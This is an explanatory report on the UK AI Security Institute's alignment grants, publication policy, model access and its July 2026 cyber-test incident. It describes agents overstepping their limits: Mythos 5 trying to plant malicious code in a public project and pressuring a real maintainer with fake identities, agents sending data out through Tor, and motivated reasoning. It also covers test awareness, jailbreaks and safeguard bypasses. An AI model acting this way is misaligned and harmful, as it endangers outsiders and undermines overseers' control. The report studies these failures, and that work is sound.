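AISI also pays people outside government to study alignment. Since July 2025 it has led the Alignment Project, an international fund for universities, charities and companies. When the fund opened, Irving said alignment research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's partners announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

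### Who can apply

Researchers of any nationality can apply from any country. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a university, research body, non-profit organisation or company. Doctoral students can take part but usually can't lead, because most universities don't employ them. AISI offered to match independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them.

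Proposals have to address one of two questions set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, which corresponds roughly to control, is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt to. The second, roughly alignment, is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for grant-seekers, included cognitive science, benchmark design and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the subjects.

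AISI encouraged applications from people who had never worked on alignment, but warned that it was less likely to fund anyone without evidence of successful research. Non-technical proposals were also eligible.

### How the partners choose

In the first round, applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal, with no more than 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. Reviewers passed only proposals that they judged relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something usable, from teams they thought could deliver the work.

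AISI then gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who helped improve its plan and budget over three or four weeks. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and the partners funded 60, so about one application in 13 succeeded. Most rejections came at the first stage, when research sponsors reviewed the applications. AISI's own researchers therefore had more influence over the result than the use of an independent panel might suggest. The timetable gave them only about a week between the application deadline and the shortlist.

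### What grantees receive and what they owe

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the partners may consider larger amounts. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and regular advice from an AISI researcher. Companies may instead receive venture capital from a private investor in exchange for a share of the business.

AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears. Under DSIT's template contract for the projects it funds itself, grantees must spend the money first and claim it back by the tenth working day of the next month. DSIT then has up to 30 days after approving the claim to pay. A small charity that paid its researchers in January might not get the money back until the middle of March. This delay matters little to a large university but could deter a new organisation. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

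DSIT also reviews progress every month. It can change the scope of the work with reasonable notice, and can end the grant without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice.

The contract has no general requirement to publish, but grantees must send AISI a final report and can spend grant money on publishing their results. AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, and that projects with venture capital might have commercial secrets to protect. The contract's confidentiality clause covers DSIT's information, but grantees own what they produce, so most could probably publish without permission. DSIT gets a free, permanent licence to use the work in other projects, which includes the right to publish it.

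### Security checks

Neither the application rules nor DSIT's template contract requires grantees to hold a security clearance. AISI checks that an applicant's organisation is legally registered, financially sound and not a fraud risk. It reserves the right to make further checks, which it doesn't describe.

The contract mentions national security only once, in a clause that lets DSIT stop the grant and demand its money back if a change of ownership at the grantee's organisation raises national security concerns. Grantees must also obey export control laws, which in some countries restrict the sharing of sensitive technology. Other funders may use different contracts, so a partner could in principle add its own security conditions.

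### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund began with just over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total.

| Type of partner | Partners | Amounts announced |
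|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None separately |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI £5.6 million; AWS up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Charities, philanthropic funds and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | CIFAR $1 million, presumably Canadian |

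The CIFAR money supports four Canadian projects under a research programme linked to Canada's AI safety institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that each grant was $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. If these are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth roughly £90,000, far below the fund's maximum.

If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. But when ministers announced the total, they described the money as "available" and said a second round would open that summer, so they may have meant to keep some of it for later rounds. Holding back £7 million, for example, would have reduced the average to about £333,000.

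AISI has since said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. On those figures, an average of £450,000 per project is about right. But the total may include computing credits from AWS. If it includes all £5 million of those credits, the average cash award would be closer to £367,000.

The second round did not open on schedule. By August 2026, AISI said on the website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. If the first round used all £27 million, the partners would need new money for a second. It is early to judge the fund by its results, because the partners recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, and the longest will run into 2028.

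### Four of the projects

The project closest to AISI's own work is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where three research leaders are studying whether models can tell that they are being tested, the problem that weakened AISI's sabotage tests. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the DSIT grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The team plans to release benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, and recipes for deliberately training models to have this flaw, so that other researchers can practise removing it.

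Bei Jiang, a researcher at the University of Alberta, is working on the statistics of very rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous no more than once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Jiang wants to apply statistical tools designed for rare events, which are underused in evaluating language models, according to Brooks. Better estimates would also help AISI interpret its own sabotage tests.

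Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are leading a project on the incentives and information around an AI system. One part concerns memory, which a developer can erase in an AI system but an employer can't erase in a person. Erasing it might be useful in testing, for instance, because a model that remembered earlier tests could learn to recognise the next one. The economists also want to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time.

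The fourth project uses ideas from physics. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can do equally well, and developers can't easily predict which set the usual methods will find. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They will examine whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether it would let developers steer training towards an aligned model rather than a simpler, misaligned one. This is probably the most speculative of the four projects, and a company with a product to release would have little reason to pay for it.

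### The earlier systemic safety grants

AISI's first grant programme was smaller and had a different purpose. It gave up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most in total, to 20 projects on how society could cope with AI. The subjects included AI in the courts, disinformation during security incidents, and ways of learning from AI accidents. None of the 20 titles mentions bias, which ministers excluded from AISI's remit in 2025.

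The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a selection process almost the reverse of the Alignment Project's. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Two parts of UKRI, the government's main research funder, ran the evaluation. Every project included at least one British organisation, whereas the Alignment Project's first 60 projects span eight countries.

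AISI also has a Challenge Fund for research on subjects such as cyber attacks and misuse. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page.

### Reaching people AISI could not clear

One argument for these grants is that they let a partly secret organisation work with people to whom it could never give security clearance. A researcher who has spent their whole career in Germany or California would not meet the residence requirement for most British clearances, but can lead a grant-funded project as soon as the contract is signed.

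Many of AISI's research posts don't require security clearance, so clearance is often not what keeps outside researchers from joining. Bergemann and Morris, for example, hold named chairs at leading American universities and would be unlikely to give them up for a civil service salary in London, even if no one vetted them. The grants therefore solve a wider recruitment problem, of which vetting is one part.

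Under DSIT's licence, a security-cleared AISI team could apply a grantee's method to a classified problem without telling the grantee or paying for it. Monthly calls with sponsors may also let AISI learn of a useful finding before anyone publishes it.

Sponsors can't share information with grantees as freely as grantees can share it with them, because some of the sponsors' evidence is secret. The published terms also don't promise grantees access to unreleased models. The grants give AISI more people to work on problems it can describe openly, which include most of alignment.

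### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in what alignment researchers conclude. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its grant did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more proposals that experts had already reviewed. It also argued that independent researchers are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner, helps to administer the money.

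That is a reasonable safeguard against a company choosing its own critics, but it is incomplete because the fund's rules allow each partner to apply its own criteria, even if OpenAI chose not to. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is also one of the fund's expert advisers. The AI Security Institute says that these advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus.

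Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The project fits the fund's aims well. AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this one.

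A further worry is that AISI tests OpenAI's models while leading a fund that OpenAI helps to pay for. The best evidence against AISI softening its findings is that it published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra seven months after the grant. But the funding gives OpenAI more influence, because it could withdraw its money as well as its models. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new funding to questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country controls the technology it relies on.

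Government funding also comes with restrictions. DSIT's grantees can't spend it on lobbying, such as campaigning for a new law, though they can publish their findings, give evidence to Parliament and offer independent advice to officials. The fund also excludes general training costs and will not pay for a full four-year doctorate, so it helps established researchers more than those still in training.

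The £27 million total is also small, at less than half of AISI's own planned budget for one year. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asked whether safety spending could keep pace with the industry's growth.

### Whether AISI should be a funder at all

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not fund outside research. In November 2026 they called its technical staff its most critical asset and warned against overstretching them. They want AISI to focus on work where it adds something unique. They don't develop the point about research funding. AISI had been awarding grants for more than a year by then.

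This rough estimate of staff time uses invented figures for how long each task takes. Reading 800 short proposals at half an hour each would take 400 hours, and helping 101 shortlisted teams for five hours each would take about 500. Monthly calls with 60 projects, at two hours each including preparation, would add 1,440 hours over a year. The total is about one and a half full-time researchers, or less if partners such as CIFAR supervise some of the projects.

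For an institute of AISI's size, this seems a reasonable amount of work for directing £27 million of research. But it falls mostly on the alignment team, whose members have their own research to do. The objection would be much stronger if AISI ran a new round every year while the first 60 projects were still going.

The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone else could choose the projects well. An ordinary research council knows how to run grants but may have few reviewers who can tell a promising alignment proposal from a fashionable one. For research on verifying AI systems, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set priorities in partnership with ARIA. AISI could do something similar for alignment by choosing the questions and advising on the shortlist while UKRI or ARIA handled the contracts, payments and monthly reports.

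## What is published and what is withheld

Most researchers who receive AISI grants own their results and can publish them. AISI's own staff are civil servants, who need official permission to publish what they learn at work. Some of that information comes from AI companies or intelligence agencies, so a result can stay inside government even when the people who produced it want to share it.

### From a test result to a publication

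If AISI found a way of wording requests that got past an unreleased model's safeguards and obtained real help with a cyber attack, it would tell the developer, which could fix the flaw, and the parts of government that deal with such attacks. AISI's research agenda listed three main ways its findings have an effect: informing governments and their security partners, shaping international standards, and helping developers. It did not list informing the public. A finding may therefore have served most of its official purpose before anyone considers publishing it.

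AISI can then publish everything, publish nothing, or publish part of the finding, for instance by reporting how long the attack took to develop without naming the model. It has three main reasons to hold something back:

| Reason | Example | When the reason might lapse |
|---|---|---|
| National security | The intelligence that led AISI to test for a certain skill | Perhaps not for decades |
| Confidentiality promised to a developer | The score of an unreleased model | Often when the developer releases the model |
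| Danger of helping an attacker | The wording that got past the safeguards | When the developer fixes the flaw, if it can |

The invented finding could fall under all of these if AISI had designed the test around secret intelligence.

AISI does not always say which reason applies. In the agenda, it said that "the sensitivity of our work" prevented it from publishing the full scope of its methods and objectives, which could refer to any of the three reasons. Readers who are told only that a result is sensitive don't know whether or when to expect it, even if it is only waiting for a product launch and is likely to appear in a few months.

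Kyle gave the broadest rule in his Munich speech, that the government could not publicly discuss its results from testing models from around the world. AISI has been more open in practice, and has since published findings on the hacking skills of the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But neither Kyle's speech nor the agenda covers who decides what to publish, or how a researcher could challenge a refusal.

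### The law on secrecy and disclosure

Because AISI is part of a government department, anyone can ask it for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the Act has exemptions that match each reason for withholding. Section 23 covers anything that relates to GCHQ, including the NCSC, or that GCHQ supplied directly or indirectly. Officials can use it without considering whether disclosure would be in the public interest. Section 24 protects national security more generally and would be more likely to be used for material from Dstl, but it requires officials to consider the public interest. Under either section, they can also refuse to say whether they hold the information.

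Section 41 protects information that AISI received in confidence, such as a company's description of its safeguards. It less clearly covers a test score, because AISI produced the score itself. To withhold a score, officials would probably rely on section 43, which protects commercial interests but requires them to weigh the public interest. Section 31, on preventing crime, could cover the details of an attack. An applicant who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

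Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure about security, intelligence, defence or international relations without authority. The Act also covers information whose release is likely to lead to a crime, which could include a working method of attack. It doesn't protect company secrets as such, so an AISI employee who leaked the design of a commercial model would be more likely to face dismissal and a civil claim.

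### The missing work on dual-use science

In its May 2025 agenda, AISI listed dual-use science, its work on chemistry and biology, but said in a footnote that the document would not cover it. Readers could tell that this work existed and that AISI considered it a priority, but not what the researchers were trying to find out. For criminal misuse, by contrast, AISI printed a sample question and explained how it graded the answers.

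Seven months later, AISI did publish some chemistry and biology scores, including results from a study in which people without expertise tried to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. AISI therefore seems more willing to publish how well models do than how it tests them, which is sensible if the main worry is that the tests would help someone build a weapon.

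On 26 October 2026, AISI published two more posts on biology. One was about whether developers can make biological models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. For the other, researchers tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological AI tool from its published description. This matters for publication policy because scientists sometimes publish a paper but restrict access to the software, which offers much less protection if an agent can recreate the software from the paper.

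### What readers can check in the Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public summary of two years of testing. It combined results from more than 30 AI systems. Its main findings on security included:

- Cyber skills. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.
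- Biology. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on AISI's questions. The best models did about 60 per cent better, which means a score of roughly 61 per cent.
- Safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested. It needed 10 minutes of expert effort for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.
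- Loss of control. Success on simplified self-copying tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in about two years. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming.

The report covered models released up to October 2025, so these figures are now out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling in cyber tasks had sped up.

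Outsiders can check some parts of the report well. AISI used public data to compare open and closed models, and published its study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. The chemistry and biology results are the hardest to check. AISI gave the number of questions, the experts' scores and the number of times it repeated each task, but kept the questions private and withheld its methods for high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". Outsiders cannot judge from these details whether the questions cover the skills that a weapon-maker would lack.

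AISI also left out the names of models and companies, explaining that it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. As a result, the report doesn't identify the recent systems that gave way to basic attacks anyone could find. Those names may be the most useful information it withholds, since the systems' customers would presumably want to know them. But naming the systems could also have directed attackers to the weakest product and annoyed companies whose cooperation AISI needs. Both are plausible reasons for anonymity, though AISI didn't cite them.

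In some cases, AISI disclosed that it was reporting only part of its results. It gave results for the first three of nine stages in one simulated cyber attack, and for 11 of its 20 self-copying evaluations. Readers cannot tell whether the omitted results would change the conclusions.

Ministers' summary of the report was more reassuring than the report itself. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said that "no models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI had said only that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or underperform. It also reported that a few models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

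### Reports that name the model

AISI publishes some findings in reports on individual named models. The first two, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came out in November and December 2024. AISI had tested many other models by the time Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that these were still the only two for which it had published performance tests.

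AISI has named models more often since spring 2026. Within about four months it published reports on the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, and in September it reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. AISI has not explained the change. The models had become much better at hacking, which made the results more important to people who defend computer networks. The companies may also have become more willing to let AISI name their models.

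A report that names the model it tested is easier to check than a trend line, because another laboratory can test the same model, if it is available, and compare results. For instance, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. An outside laboratory could confirm that the model is unusually good at such attacks, but would need AISI's practice network to repeat the exact test. AISI may also have tested a version with some safeguards switched off, which most outsiders can't get.

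### The incident of July 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI published an account of a failure in its own testing. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

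The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) make it possible to complete the breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
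| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. Another agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being alert.

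AISI acknowledged that it had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI said this did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents had also broken the rules in runs with correct instructions.

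It withheld the names of the people and the software project, the transcripts, and, in its public summary, the names of the other five models. Privacy easily justifies withholding the people's names, though it is not one of the three reasons discussed earlier. There is less reason to withhold the names of the five models. Naming them would have shown readers which ones behaved well in 44 runs, although that is too few to show that any of them is safe.

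AISI stressed that the test conditions did not reflect public access to these models. This was true, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive work, without the safety classifiers in its general product. Some real users therefore work in conditions closer to those of the test than AISI's statement implied.

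AISI deserves credit for publishing so much within a week. But the incident is a weak test of whether AISI would reveal a failure nobody else knew about, because keeping this one secret would have been hard, and disclosing it later would have been embarrassing. The agents had acted publicly on GitHub. The maintainer had seen the malicious code, and a member of the public had been suspicious enough to open it in an isolated system. AISI also had to tell GitHub and the people affected. OpenAI had disclosed an incident on 21 July, and Anthropic has disclosed four.

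### Outside review

In August, AISI said it intended to have the evaluation group METR independently review the incident, though they had not yet agreed on the review's scope. In October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and other access. No METR review appears to have been published by early December.

For now, the two detailed investigations come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. Both organisations published on 23 October. Each did its own analysis, but they worked closely and discussed their findings. They agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. The public got only excerpts. Having two sets of researchers is better than having one, but both organisations had an interest in what the investigations concluded.

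AISI also looked for earlier incidents it might have missed, scanning around 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews. The search could turn up failures that no outsider had noticed, so what AISI publishes about it will test its openness more than the July incident did.

### What the October reports added

The first follow-up, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), disclosed that AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. With help from the NCSC, staff had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how they designed the evaluations. AISI was resuming most of its testing about nine weeks after the incident.

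In August, AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, called it "uncertain" how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later study of why the model had behaved as it did, tried to settle the question by experiment.

An agent on a long task can't keep everything in view, so its software periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 steps in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and would hurt anyone.

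After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 statements, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would do real harm.

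Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the instructions were not evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of bad argument, and all the ones they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was probably to complete the task.

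This is fairly strong evidence that the August explanation was incomplete. Open internet access and faulty instructions gave the model the opportunity, but they don't explain why it ignored clear signs that its target was a real person. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers relied on what models wrote in their reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour, and knew little about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

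Researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the behaviour was common. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four, including Anthropic's newer models, did so in 1 per cent of runs or fewer.

The newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit Anthropic's apparent rapid improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested. AISI depends heavily on Anthropic for access, so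 its willingness to publish a less flattering interpretation than Anthropic's is a good sign.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed that the people were real. But in July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real, and the researchers advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model describes its situation as a simulation.

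In a summary of the study, AISI (2026) also wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Spotting selective publication

Outsiders can rule out the most obvious kind of selective publication, in which AISI reports only what flatters it and its partners, because it has disclosed both the July incident and the cheating in its cyber evaluations. In April 2026 it also described how an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out AISI's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

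Subtler selection is much harder to detect. Suppose AISI runs 20 tests on a model and publishes five. Readers would think the model more dangerous than it is if AISI chose the five most alarming results, and safer than it is if AISI chose the five mildest. They couldn't tell from the five reports which it had done. The Trends Report is open to this doubt because readers don't know how AISI chose its results. The account of the July incident leaves less room for doubt because AISI gave the total number of runs and the number that went wrong.

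Other testers can partly check AISI's findings. AISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so two governments back it, and anyone can compare AISI's findings on released models with those of METR or the companies. Secret findings on chemical and biological weapons can't be checked this way, because few other bodies have the knowledge to run the tests, and those that do have similar reasons not to publish their results.

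Medicine had the same problem when drug companies published their successful trials but not their failed ones. Part of the solution was to register trials before they began, so that anyone could see which results were missing. AISI could keep a similar list of its unpublished results, giving the date, the model, the general subject and the reason for withholding each one. Intelligence agencies might object to some entries, since even the subject of a test can reveal what worries them. For most other tests, AISI could add the entry once the model was on sale and the company no longer needed to keep its existence secret.

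## Access to unreleased models and its dependence on Washington

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer chooses to share it. AISI began this testing in the winter of 2023–24 and has since announced voluntary partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the autumn of 2026 it became clear that a developer's consent might not be enough, because the American government could object.

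### What developers hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on the same day in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received unfinished safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected.

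If a protected model gives a tester no useful help with a pathogen, either the model lacks the information or a safeguard blocked it. Testers can find out which by measuring the model's knowledge on an unprotected version, then see how much of that knowledge they can extract from the protected one. Anthropic's testers developed their attacks in that order, starting with the unprotected model and refining the attacks as the company added defences.

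Testers can develop attacks faster when they can see how a safeguard reaches its decisions. Anthropic showed the testers the scores from its classifiers, the AI systems that screen conversations for forbidden content, so the testers could tell whether a change in wording had helped. OpenAI let AISI read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for misuse.

The testers found serious flaws. One of Anthropic's early classifiers let harmful content through if the text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised whole conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards rather than just blocking it. Anthropic did not say which of the two governments' teams found which flaw. AISI's work with OpenAI led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, when the AISI and OpenAI teams met about once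 a week. By the end, AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards were much stronger. A universal attack was still possible, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

These are the companies' accounts, and both had reason to present the work as a success. But AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Real attackers would have neither, so a successful attack by AISI doesn't mean a criminal could do the same.

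Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI, use three levels to describe how much of a model an outside tester can see. AISI's known access fits them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the tester gets | Examples from AISI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Ordinary queries |
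| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as raw reasoning or the probabilities of possible next words, and fuller documentation | Reasoning of Anthropic's models and of OpenAI's safety monitor; details of safeguards |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design and its training data | None in the companies' accounts |

The levels do not show whether the safeguards are on. A tester could have a completely unprotected model and still see only its answers.

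AISI has unusually deep access to companies' safeguards but knows much less about how the companies train their models. This gap hinders alignment research more than misuse testing. AISI can find out whether a model will help with a cyber attack just by trying to make it do so. But researchers trying to explain why, in July 2026, Mythos 5 ignored signs that its target was a real person would want to know what its training had rewarded.

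### What developers want in return

Neither company's account sets out the security conditions that AISI had to accept. The report by Hurel and colleagues gives a good idea of what developers worry about, but it covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

The main fear is theft. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the full model online, including its weights. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a rival could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since an attacker could use it to plant a lasting fault.

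They recommend that evaluators screen their staff, log their sessions and destroy data when the contract requires it. Accounts would expire automatically, and testers would see only what their task requires. They also suggest that developers vary access according to a tester's clearance or the scope of the evaluation. Another proposed term would require testers to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours if they discover a dangerous capability.

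Developers also want some control over publication. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers of GPT-5 worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results. After release, they could publish independent tests of the public version without approval. They could also ask OpenAI not to retain their data, where technically feasible. A similar data-retention term would be valuable to AISI because its questions about weapons are sensitive, but it is not clear whether AISI had one.

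In the AISI incident of July 2026, the danger came from what the models themselves did with their internet access, not from theft. The report by Hurel and colleagues mostly sets this risk aside and concentrates on people who steal or misuse a model, or expose it by accident. AISI had been able to switch off the developers' cyber filters because, it explained, it was a "trusted testing partner". A company that lends out an unprotected model now has to consider what the model might do from the tester's computers, as well as who might steal it.

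### Testing with the Americans

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. AISI's first two reports on named models, published late that year, came from joint tests with the American institute.

The partnership survived the change of American administration in 2025. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said that AISI was a partner in the American work with OpenAI and Anthropic described that September. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This was an easy subject to cooperate on, since both governments want to know how capable Chinese models are and the result did not embarrass an American company.

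Meanwhile, CAISI was securing its own access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI announced its partnership with Microsoft the same day. Because of CAISI's agreements, American officials needed less British help to see new models than in 2024.

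### From April to October 2026

AISI's access peaked in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

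The American government tightened its control in June. President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But the Commerce Department also issued an export control directive to Anthropic, which withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration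 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

These restrictions blocked AISI's access only briefly, if at all. By 25 July, about six weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) concluded in July that companies were losing control over who could use their models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it covered testing by allies.

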